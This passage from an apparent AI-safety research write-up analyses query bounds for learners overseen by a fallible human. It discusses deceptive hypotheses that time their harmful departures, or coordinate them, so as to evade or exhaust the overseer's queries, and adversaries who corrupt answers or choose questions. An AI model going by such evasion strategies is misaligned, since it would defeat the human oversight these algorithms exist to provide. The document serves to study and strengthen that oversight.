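Each exposure also gives the human a chance to endorse the harmful answer. If the human errs 1 percent of the time, 2,047 queries lead to about 20 such endorsements and 10,200 lead to about 102.

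The table covers deceptive hypotheses that openly give a different answer. A hypothesis that predicts probabilities can differ from the truth by less. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose comment posed the hard case with N hypotheses, raised this possibility in reply to Kosoy. He expected the bound to generalize to order (m/δ)² for humans whose answers are partly random, because deceptive behavior could then consist of small shifts in probability. He gave no derivation, but small shifts do take many answers to detect, since the evidence per answer falls with the square of the shift. If the truth gives an answer a probability of 50 percent and a deceptive hypothesis gives it 51 percent, moving the odds by 6.6 bits takes about 23,000 answers on average. For the m and δ in the table, (m/δ)² is about a million.

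Cohen was a little less sure than Kosoy that the deterministic result would carry over to random answers. He pointed out that query probabilities can shrink toward zero and still have an infinite sum, which can't happen when each probability is either 0 or 1.

### The dispute over m/δ

Christiano doubted that m/δ has a useful limit because the models can be very long. If a model is a trillion bits long, he argued, it would not be surprising if specifying the intended model took 100 bits more than specifying an effective deceptive one. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would then favor the deceptive model by a factor of 2^100, and making a number of queries proportional to that is infeasible.

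Cohen expected the deceptive model to be the longer one. Christiano answered that, if so, the designer could solve the problem without any queries by using the simplest model that fits the data. Cohen agreed and thought this the most likely outcome, but he worked on the cautious imitator in case it didn't happen.

Cohen also thought that the linear dependence would start late. Most models with more prior weight than the truth would quickly fail on ordinary data, so each early answer would remove a large share of the weight. Only competent deceptive models would survive this phase, and by then the weight of the truth would be close to the ratio of honest to deceptive weight. Cohen found it acceptable for the number of queries to be linear in the inverse of that ratio. Christiano wanted the early phase formalized, because the theorem would otherwise leave out the step the argument depends on.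 Cohen conceded that the phase might be hard to formalize except as an extra assumption.

Much of the exchange concerned timing. Deceptive models exhaust the human fastest if each errs at a different moment, but Cohen saw no reason for any of them to go first, since the others would get the benefit. Some moments also offer more influence than others, so he expected many models to err together, and one query would then expose them all. Christiano replied that if there are two billion competent deceptive models and the designer will tolerate a billion queries, the learner must ask with probability at most one half at some of the two billion best opportunities. A model that errs at one of these does at least half the expected harm of erring unqueried at the two-billionth-best opportunity. Cohen objected that the learner doesn't fix its queries in advance but asks when a model departs from the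 rest, so while an honest model is in the top set, any deceptive model that errs will trigger a query.

Another participant then suggested that the deceptive models might all match the truth's predictions until it dropped out of the top set, and only then diverge together. Cohen's remark about the inverse weight was his answer to this. Matching predictions alone can't push the truth out, so with a low enough α it never drops out. But that answer requires the human's replies to be correctly modelled. If the human makes slips that the true hypothesis doesn't account for, a group of deceptive models that predicts them gains weight relative to the truth with each slip, and can push it out of the top set before diverging.

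Kosoy at first argued that a very high ratio would mean we probably do live in a simulation run by such agents, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI risk. She later withdrew this argument, accepting that a simulation hypothesis can explain in few bits why the learner finds itself at a point where an attack would be worthwhile. An honest hypothesis, by contrast, needs bits to specify the "bridge rules" that connect its physics to the learner's observations.

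Her revised prior puts little penalty on complex bridge rules, whichever hypothesis uses them. It draws a program from the usual prior favoring short ones, then a number n from a distribution with a high average, then a random machine with n states that processes the program's output. The program stands for the physics and the machine for the bridge rules, so the simulation hypothesis gains no advantage by shortening them. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining fault in a hand-written prior. He preferred a learner able to notice whatever an agent inside one of its hypotheses could notice. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that most biases in the prior would favor simulators that had evolved in worlds with the same bias, and would therefore change m and δ by similar factors. The argument is plausible but informal, and a ratio of 2^100 leaves little room for any difference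 between those factors.

### Selective sampling with a noisy expert

Learning theorists have proved bounds on how many questions a learner asks a noisy human, without considering deception. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives a question in each round, predicts one of several answers and may then ask an expert. The expert's reply is random, with probabilities given by an unknown function from a known class, and the most probable reply counts as correct. The margin is the difference in probability between this reply and the second most probable one. For an expert who answers yes-or-no questions with error rate p, the margin is 1 − 2p.

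Their learner has no cut-off on weights. Instead, it keeps every function whose predictions on past queries are close enough to its own, measured by the sum of squared differences. It queries the overseer when some function in this set differs from its own prediction by enough to reverse the answer. The designer sets the permitted distance so that the true function stays in the set with probability 1 − f. This distance depends on f only through a term proportional to log(1/f), so it grows slowly as f shrinks.

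For N functions and a margin of at least r on every question, the bounds are of order

(log N)/r for the regret, and N · (log N)/r² for the queries.

Regret here is how many more times the learner disagrees with the expert's replies than it would if it always predicted the correct answer. Each wrong prediction adds at least r to the regret on average, so the number of wrong predictions is of order (log N)/r². Wu and colleagues' bound for a learner that sees a label in every round has the same form.

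With 2^20 hypotheses and an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 15 million queries, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. The earlier limit for the error-rate learner was 7.1 million. At an error rate of 40 percent, the formula gives 363 million. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. The hard classes contain many functions that each differ from the truth on one question, as in Christiano's example. For one class of √T functions, where T is the number of rounds, any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has regret of at least √T in some case.

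If the questions come independently from one fixed distribution, a smaller quantity replaces N in the query bound. A designer worried about deceptive hypotheses can't count on this assumption, because such a hypothesis may first predict wrongly on a question unlike any before it.

Questions on which the expert is nearly undecided can take many replies to settle, so the bounds allow up to one query for each such question. In an extension to tasks of several steps, Sekhari and colleagues count only the undecided moments that the expert's best policy would encounter. If a driver is confident on familiar roads but unsure in an emergency that good driving avoids, the emergency is not counted. They also show that asking can be essential when the expert is noisy. For some tasks of H steps, a learner that only watches recordings of the noisy expert needs on the order of 2^H of them, because the expert's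 mistakes lead away from the situations the learner needs to see.

### An advisor that only has to be sane

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes less about the human. The learner can act or delegate to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The environment may contain traps, states from which the learner can never recover the lost value. An advisor is called sane if it never takes an action that leads into a trap and it takes the best action with a probability above some small number s. A sane advisor may therefore choose badly most of the time, as long as the bad choices are reversible.

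Each of Kosoy's N hypotheses describes the environment and the advisor's behavior, and all start with equal weight. The algorithm works in fixed-length intervals.

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and plan to follow the best policy for it during the interval.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that still counts. If any of them says the advisor would never take this action, delegate.
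3. Update the weights from what happens, and discard every hypothesis whose weight falls below the cut-off α.

The check in step 2 treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, because a sane advisor doesn't take actions that lead into a trap.

Kosoy includes the cost of discarding in the bounds. Up to a constant factor, the chance of more than K delegations, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

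αN + (ln N) · (1/s + |A|) / (Kα).

The first term accounts for the chance of discarding the true hypothesis. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, explains it as a small chance per discard multiplied by the number of discards. When all N hypotheses have equal weight, w* is 1/N, so αN equals Cohen and colleagues' α/w*. The two learners run the same risk of discarding the true hypothesis, but the downside of lowering the cut-off grows at a different rate for each.

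| Learner | Chance of losing h* | Growth of the query bound as α falls |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the likelihood | at most α/w* | log(1/α) for each rival |
| Kosoy's delegative learner | of order αN | 1/α |
| Cohen and colleagues' imitator | at most α/w* | 1/α³, for the sum of cubed probabilities |

The rates differ partly because the imitator has to handle any environment and any random behavior, whereas Kosoy's learner only has to handle environments with finitely many states and actions. With the recommended parameters, making the learner's time horizon 10,000 times longer raises Kosoy's delegation bound tenfold and cuts the bound on the average loss to a tenth.

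The sanity condition covers only some human errors. The hypotheses can include an advisor who often makes harmless mistakes, so those mistakes don't mislead the learner. But every hypothesis assigns zero probability to the advisor taking an action that is a trap under that hypothesis. If the advisor accidentally takes an action that really is a trap, the action causes harm, and Bayes' rule also removes every hypothesis under which it is a trap. The action is safe under all the remaining hypotheses. Where other copies of the system can repeat the mistake, the learner fails in the same way as the deterministic learner.

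Adding an error rate would give every advisor action a nonzero probability under every hypothesis, which would disable the safety check. The designer would have to replace "never" in step 2 with a threshold and show that it still works despite rare slips. Kosoy's post describes the requirement on the advisor as unrealistic for humans, even in a version that lets the advisor become unreliable in certain corrupt states. It also rules out using the method to prevent catastrophes that the advisor couldn't have avoided alone.

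### Acting on a reply and learning from it

The learner uses a human reply both as evidence about which hypothesis is true and as an instruction for what to do now. The repairs concern its use as evidence. Under every repair, a learner that does what the human says still acts wrongly on about a fraction p of its queries, so a repair that protects the weights by making the learner ask more often also leads to more wrong actions.

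Sekhari and colleagues' learner uses the expert's reply only as evidence. It acts on its own prediction even in rounds when it asks, so the expert's mistakes never become actions. With a million hypotheses and an error rate of 1 percent, it makes on the order of 14 wrong acts, ignoring constants, compared with the figure of about 71,000 given earlier for the error-rate learner.

This is a good trade if all errors are equally bad. If one error may be irreversible, it gives up the main reason for asking. Suppose deceptive hypotheses hold 90 percent of the weight and h* holds 10 percent. When the deceptive hypotheses first disagree with h*, the learner asks the human but acts on the deceptive hypotheses' answer, and the correction comes too late. The bound allows a handful of wrong acts, and any of them could be the irreversible one.

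A designer could also let the learner update on the reply first and then act on whichever answer has more weight. With η at 1 percent, a reply overturns odds of up to 99 to 1. If a single hypothesis with a millionth of the weight disagrees with the rest and the doctor mistypes in its favor, the learner would still prescribe the correct dose. But the learner could also overrule a correct human if the hypotheses that contradict the human hold more than 99 percent of the weight, and deceptive hypotheses may hold that much.

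Asking the human again is safer than overruling the reply. If the learner repeats the question only when the reply contradicts the hypotheses that hold most of the weight, it catches the mistyped dose with one extra query. It does not catch a wrong reply that agrees with those hypotheses, and a second reply helps only if the human doesn't repeat the mistake.

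## Human errors that are concentrated, repeated or adversarial

The α/w* bound on losing the true hypothesis h* requires that every reply have at most an η chance of being wrong. The human's measured error rate on typical questions may be too low a value for η, because queries triggered by disagreement are not typical questions.

### Why queries attract errors

Suppose a doctor errs on 1 percent of prescriptions, and the learner's hypotheses agree on 98 percent of them. The hypotheses disagree on the other 2 percent, which involve unusual drug combinations or borderline test results, and the doctor gets 30 percent of those wrong. These contested prescriptions account for 0.6 errors per 100 prescriptions, and the routine ones account for 0.4. An audit of randomly chosen prescriptions finds an error rate of 1 percent, so the designer sets η to 1 percent. But the learner asks only about the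 contested prescriptions, where the error rate is 30 times as high.

Each contested query then multiplies a rival's expected odds against h* by

0.7 · 1/99 + 0.3 · 99 ≈ 29.7.

The bound holds only if this factor is at most 1. As with any η that is too low, the log-odds still move toward the truth on average, here by (1 − 0.6) · 6.6 = 2.7 bits per contested query. But a short run of wrong replies can push h* below the cut-off first.

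The table covers a case in which the human errs on 30 percent of queries and h* has one rival, which starts with the same weight and answers every query differently. The last column gives the average number of queries needed to turn a thousandfold lead for the rival into a thousandfold lead for h*.

| Assumed error rate η | Surplus of wrong replies that puts the rival 500 to 1 ahead | Chance that it ever occurs | Queries to reverse a thousandfold lead |
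|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 18% | 8 |
| 10% | 3 | 7.9% | 16 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.4% | 25 |
| 30% | 8 | 0.1% | 41 |

The bound also holds with η at 30 percent, where it limits the chance in the third column to 1 in 500. The learner needs about five times as many queries as with η at 1 percent, and it acts on a wrong reply in 30 percent of its queries.

The human's error rate on queries may also rise as the learner improves. Suppose the learner is looking for a patient's highest safe dose. Early on, its hypotheses differ on doses that any doctor can judge. Later they differ only on doses close to the limit, where the doctor is nearly guessing. *Actively Learning Hemimetrics with Applications to Eliciting User Preferences* (2016) models such a user, whose error rate is exactly 1/2 when the value in the question equals the one the learner is looking for.

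Golovin and colleagues ran simulations in which question selection interacted with noise in the answers. The learner had to find out which of four economic theories governed a simulated person's choices between pairs of gambles. The person reliably chose the better gamble if the difference was large, and chose at random if the two were equally good. Three common methods of selecting questions did significantly worse than selecting them at random. One of the three, uncertainty sampling, selects the question whose reply is hardest to predict. A reply can be hard to predict because the theories predict different choices or because the person is indifferent, and in the second case the reply gives little evidence about which theory is right.

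Letting the human decline to answer could turn some of these errors into useful information. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) studies labelers who may err or abstain, and builds on earlier work in which they abstain more often near the boundary between the two answers. Its algorithm learns from both the labels and the abstentions. This helps when the overseer knows which questions are hard, but not when they are confidently mistaken.

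To set η, the designer needs the error rate on contested questions, which a random audit measures poorly. Among 1,000 random prescriptions, only about 20 would be contested, so the estimated error rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Checking 200 contested prescriptions against known correct answers would reduce the standard error to about 3 points. Even then, the estimate would come from past disagreements, and the remaining hypotheses may disagree about harder questions.

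### Error rates that vary but stay below one half

Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the human's error rate can vary from question to question but never exceeds a ceiling η below 1/2. The learner knows the ceiling but not the rate on any given question. Wu and colleagues state the mistake bound of Ben-David and colleagues for this case, in which an adversary can choose any rate from 0 to η in each round.

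The mistake bound and the α/w* bound both depend on the ceiling for the human's error rate, not on the average rate. With a million hypotheses and a label in every round, raising the ceiling from 1 to 30 percent raises the mistake bound from 17 to 165. The bound is 165 even if the error rate averages 1 percent and reaches 30 percent on only some questions.

Near a decision boundary, the overseer's error rate may come arbitrarily close to 1/2. The Tsybakov noise condition allows this but limits how common such questions are. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, reports a result by Huang and colleagues for a learner that asks for the answer when its surviving hypotheses disagree. The learner's expected number of wrong predictions stays bounded however many questions arrive, but its number of queries grows roughly as a power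 of the number of rounds. The power is higher when questions with error rates near 1/2 are more common. Such a learner is suitable for oversight because it asks about difficult questions instead of acting wrongly on them. But the result assumes that the questions come independently from one fixed distribution.

### When the human is usually wrong on the questions that matter

Above an error rate of 1/2, no choice of weights helps unless the learner has other information. Take two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and compare two possible worlds:

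- In the first world, h₁ is true, and the human answers 60 percent of the questions on which the two hypotheses differ wrongly.
- In the second world, h₂ is true, and the human answers 40 percent of those questions wrongly.

In both worlds, a reply to a contested question matches h₂ with probability 60 percent. Suppose the human's replies to all other questions also follow the same distribution in both worlds. The learner sees only questions and replies, so with the same prior it is equally likely to reach any given weights and take any given action in either world. A learner that settles on h₂ with probability 90 percent is right with probability 90 percent in the second world, where h₂ is true, but 10 percent in the first, where h₂ is false.

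The argument doesn't depend on the update rule, so it applies to every repair. Including an error rate in the likelihood changes the size of each update but not its direction, and tempering makes the updates smaller. If the learner instead removes a hypothesis once it exceeds a set number of contradictions, it removes h₁ first, because the human contradicts h₁ more often. More replies only make the learner more confident in h₂.

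The Hellinger gap of Wu and colleagues gives the same result. If the human's error rate can be as high as 60 percent, some distributions of replies are possible whichever answer is correct, so the gap is zero. It is also zero for a learner that assumes nothing about the human.

Human answers can favor a wrong hypothesis even when the overall error rate is low. If h₁ and h₂ differ on one question in 100, a 60 percent error rate on those questions adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The effect of the errors also depends on which two hypotheses are compared, so the true hypothesis may easily outweigh 999 rivals but lose to the one that shares the human's misconception.

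The learner can correct for these errors only with information from outside these replies. If the designer knows that this doctor is wrong about a certain drug 60 percent of the time, the learner can set η to 60 percent for questions about that drug. The log-odds step L is then −0.58 bits, so each reply slightly lowers the odds of the hypothesis it agrees with. The designer could estimate the error rate from test questions with known answers, later treatment results, or the answers of a second overseer with different training.

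### Asking the same question again

Whether repeating a query helps a learner guard against human mistakes depends on how the errors arise. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) distinguishes two models of random error. In one, the learner may repeat a query, and each reply has an independent chance of being wrong. The other has no resampling, so repeating a query gives the learner no new information.

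With fresh errors, repetition works well at low error rates. If the human errs 10 percent of the time, the majority of five replies is wrong with probability

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86 percent.

At an error rate of 30 percent, the majority of five replies is still wrong 16 percent of the time, and it takes 31 replies to bring that below 1 percent. According to *Actively Learning Hemimetrics with Applications to Eliciting User Preferences*, the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/(1/2 − p)², where p is the error rate, so a question with an error rate of 49 percent needs about 1,600 times as many as one with an error rate of 10 percent. Repetition doesn't help when the error rate is exactly 1/2, so for those questions the paper uses several different queries, at least one of which has a lower error rate.

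Unlike a slip, a misconception leads the human to give the same wrong answer every time. Most people presumably make both kinds of error. Suppose the doctor has fixed wrong beliefs about 2 percent of the questions and slips at random on 8.2 percent of the rest, again for a total error rate of 10 percent. The table compares this doctor with two others who have the same total error rate.

| Source of the 10 percent error rate | Majority of five is wrong | Correct odds factor for five identical replies |
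|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 0.86% | 59,049 |
| Misconceptions on 2% of questions, slips on the rest | 2.5% | 32 |
| Misconceptions only | 10% | 9 |

In the second row, further repetition can't bring the error rate below 2 percent. In the third, four of the five replies are wasted.

Repeating a question can also leave the learner worse off than asking once. A learner that treats the five replies as independent will shift the odds by a factor of 59,049 (15.8 bits) whenever they agree. If a misconception makes all five wrong, h* loses 15.8 bits instead of the 3.2 it would have lost to a single wrong reply.

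The designer can't detect misconceptions by checking whether the human is consistent. All three doctors are wrong equally often, but if the learner asks each question twice, the first doctor's two replies differ 18 percent of the time, the second's 15 percent and the third's never. The third doctor would therefore look the most reliable.

### Asking different questions instead

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labeled. Researchers in this field call an error persistent if repeating the question always brings the same reply. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts this with Nowak's analysis, in which the noise is independent each time a question is repeated. The paper suggests that independent noise suits measurement errors, while other applications need persistent noise.

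*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) assumes that an annotator who mislabels an example would probably repeat the mistake. Its method therefore filters out examples whose labels look wrong and asks about similar new ones instead of returning the old ones to the same annotator. This assumes that the pool contains enough similar examples. The paper adds that relabeling an example could be worthwhile with several annotators, or if the designer has good information on how often an annotator changes her mind.

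Golovin and colleagues consider a human who gives exactly one wrong answer in a set of questions. After asking all the questions, the learner can still identify h* if every two hypotheses differ on at least three of them, because the human then contradicts h* once and any other hypothesis at least twice. If h* and another hypothesis differ on only two questions, the wrong answer may leave them with one contradiction each. By the same reasoning, k persistent errors require at least 2k + 1 differences.

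A deceptive hypothesis may differ from h* on only one question, where it would give a harmful answer. If the human has a misconception about that question, the learner can't use any other question to tell which hypothesis is right.

Even if suitable questions exist, the learner must choose carefully among them. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) gives an example in which a natural rule for choosing goes wrong. Three possible causes have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first two call for one action and the third for another. One available test is a pure coin flip, and the other always reveals whether the first cause is the true one.

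For each pair of causes that call for different actions, the rule multiplies their weights. It then adds up these products and selects the test expected to reduce the sum the most. Because the weights aren't rescaled after the update, the coin flip halves every weight and cuts each product to a quarter. This lowers the sum by 0.18, from 0.24 to 0.06. The useful test lowers it by only 0.112 on average, so the rule selects the coin flip.

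Their algorithm, ECED, compares each likelihood with the highest likelihood that the same cause gives to any result, then subtracts a correction for noise. With this change, the coin flip scores zero and the useful test still scores 0.112. For yes-or-no tests with persistent errors that are independent across tests, they prove that ECED doesn't need many more tests than the best possible policy would need to meet a stricter error limit. An overseen learner can't choose its main questions, but it could use such a rule to choose follow-up questions after a surprising reply.

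Misconceptions violate the assumption that errors on different questions are independent. A doctor who confuses two drugs gives wrong answers to every question about them. Golovin and colleagues' copies can represent this because one pattern of mistakes can cover many questions. Suppose the designer gives a 1 percent probability to the pattern "this doctor confuses the two drugs". Ten wrong answers about these drugs then lower the log weight of h* by 6.6 bits in total, compared with 66 bits if the learner treated each as an independent error with a 1 percent probability.

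The learner still can't tell whether h* is true and the doctor is confused, or a rival hypothesis is true and the doctor is right, because both explanations predict the same replies. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights, h* stays at about 1 percent of their combined weight, however many more questions the learner asks about these drugs. With a cut-off below 1 percent, the learner keeps asking and acting on the wrong replies. The designer must also have thought of the misconception in advance and given it a probability.

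### Answers that an adversary corrupts

The errors discussed so far follow some pattern. Bounds for adversarial errors also cover cases where someone, such as a malicious worker on a crowdsourcing platform, chooses to give wrong answers when they do the most harm.

Regret here measures how much worse the learner does than the hypothesis that best fits the answers. For a learner that receives an answer in every round, the best regret without any assumptions is of order √(T log N), where T is the number of rounds and N the number of hypotheses. With a million of each, this is about 3,700, ignoring constants. If an adversary controls every answer, the best-fitting hypothesis need not be h*, so low regret may only mean that the learner has copied the adversary.

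*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) assumes that most of the data are uncorrupted. In each round, each hypothesis receives a random loss between 0 and 1. An adversary who sees these losses and the learner's past choices may then alter the losses the learner observes. The total corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any hypothesis's loss, and the learner does not know it. The learner's performance is measured by its regret on the unaltered losses.

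Their bound is of order

(log N)/Δ + C,

where Δ is the gap between the average loss of the best hypothesis and that of the second best. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The proof is shortest for a learner that knows Δ and uses exponential weights with a fixed penalty λ per unit of loss. The standard bound limits its regret on the altered losses to (ln N)/λ plus a term that depends on λ. Amir and colleagues show that this term is at most λ/Δ times the regret on the true losses, and that the corruption can hide at most 2C of that regret. So the expected regret R satisfies

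R ≤ (ln N)/λ + 2C + (λ/Δ) · R.

Setting λ to Δ/2 turns the last term into R/2. Subtracting R/2 from both sides and doubling gives R ≤ 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C.

No method can avoid a loss proportional to C. Amir and colleagues prove this with two hypotheses, one always right and one always wrong, with the right one chosen at random. The adversary makes both look right for the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell them apart during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

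When a human overseer supplies the answers, a hypothesis has a loss of 1 on a question if the human contradicts it and 0 otherwise. If the human's honest error rate is p on every question and the closest rival differs from h* on a share d of questions, the gap is Δ = d(1 − 2p). With p at 1 percent, d at 10 percent and a million hypotheses, the bound is about 564 + 4C, or 964 if the adversary corrupts 100 answers. But if the rival differs from h* on only one question in 10,000, the first term rises to about 564,000. A deceptive hypothesis that seldom departs from the truth makes the gap so small that this bound provides no protection.

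Amir and colleagues also analyze a version that does not require knowing Δ or C. Its penalty per contradiction shrinks each round: in round t, every contradiction so far receives a penalty of √((ln N)/t). Online mirror descent, a closely related method, instead keeps the penalty for each contradiction fixed at its value in the round when it occurred. A contradiction in round 1 then counts 100 times as much as one in round 10,000, so early wrong answers have a lasting harmful effect. With a fixed number of hypotheses, the regret of online mirror descent can be of order C/Δ instead of C.

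### Corruption when the learner gets only the answers it asks for

If a learner receives every answer, the true ones eventually outweigh a limited number of false ones, but they may not if it asks selectively, because false answers then also change what it asks about. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, study this problem for RobustCAL, a standard algorithm that works much like an overseen learner. RobustCAL requests a label whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree. At set intervals, it removes every hypothesis that the labels have contradicted much more often than they have contradicted the best remaining one.

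Raising RobustCAL's elimination threshold by half the share of questions on which the two hypotheses being compared differ makes it robust to evenly spread corruption. The algorithm then works if the total corruption at each interval is at most one eighth of the number of questions so far. This covers Huber's contamination model with a contaminated share c of up to 1/8. Without the higher threshold, the algorithm can remove the best hypothesis even when corruption stays within this limit.

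An adversary who corrupts all the early labels and then stops can still defeat the modified algorithm, even if the total corruption is small, because the algorithm removes the best hypothesis at the start and never reconsiders it. The deterministic learner fails in the same way, although RobustCAL never removes a hypothesis for a single contradiction.

Chen, Du and Jamieson's replacement, CALruption, never removes a hypothesis. It estimates how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one, and uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting a label for each question. The probability is high if the question separates hypotheses that both look good, and low if it separates only hypotheses that look bad. CALruption then weights each label by the inverse of this probability, so a label requested with a probability of 1 percent counts 100 times. The occasional requests on apparently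 settled questions allow a wrongly discredited hypothesis to recover.

After n questions, the error rate of the final hypothesis exceeds the best available by at most about

ε + 24C/n,

where ε is the target accuracy. The number of extra labels is of order C, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants are large, though. If the adversary corrupts one answer in 1,000, the second term alone is 2.4 percent. For a million hypotheses, a target of 1 percent and a 1 percent chance of failure, the theorem requires roughly 260 billion questions.

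This result has two limitations for oversight. It assumes the adversary fixes its plan before the first question, and Chen, Du and Jamieson leave adversaries who react to the learner for future work. The algorithm also decides at random whether to ask when a disagreement involves a hypothesis that looks bad, so if early corruption has made h* look bad, the learner will sometimes act wrongly without asking until h* recovers.

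### An adversary who chooses the questions

In a clean-label attack, the adversary inserts questions of its choice but cannot influence the answers, which are as reliable as any others. Goel and colleagues studied learners that may abstain under such attacks, assuming correct labels. Heinzler extends their work to a human who errs at a constant rate η. Abstaining counts as an error on ordinary questions but not on inserted ones, and the learner never finds out which questions were inserted.

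Heinzler's algorithm learns a single threshold between 0 and 1, for example the highest safe dose on a standard scale, and has access to the distribution of ordinary questions over that range.

1. If the surviving thresholds agree on a question, predict their answer. Otherwise abstain.
2. Divide the region of disagreement into three parts that ordinary questions are equally likely to fall in.
3. Wait until M labels have arrived for questions in the middle part, where M = 16(ln T)/(1 − 2η)².
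4. Remove every threshold whose error rate on these M labels exceeds the lowest one by more than (1 − 2η)/2, and return to step 1.

The middle part separates thresholds on its left from those on its right. If the true threshold is on the left, every threshold on the right disagrees with it on all M questions, so their error rates on those questions should be about 1 − 2η higher than the true threshold's. This gap is twice the margin, so the learner can reliably remove the thresholds on the right. Each update removes the true threshold with probability at most 1/T².

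Over T rounds, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most 1. The table gives the upper limit on expected abstentions for a million rounds.

| Human error rate η | Labels per update (M) | Abstentions on ordinary questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 20,100 |
| 10% | 345 | 28,100 |
| 30% | 1,382 | 84,300 |
| 40% | 5,526 | 230,000 |

The algorithm formally receives a label in every round, but it uses only those from the middle of the region of disagreement, where it has abstained. An overseen learner that asks the human instead of abstaining would therefore get every label it needs. It could ask far more questions than the table shows, because the table leaves out inserted questions. An attacker who keeps inserting questions in the outer two parts can make the learner ask indefinitely without triggering an update.

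The guarantee covers only single thresholds, and Heinzler says extending it to richer sets of hypotheses with noisy labels is considerably harder. The guarantee also depends on the constant error rate. An attacker who can choose the questions can pick the ones the human finds hardest, and if the human gets those wrong more than half the time, the M labels will point to the wrong side of the threshold.
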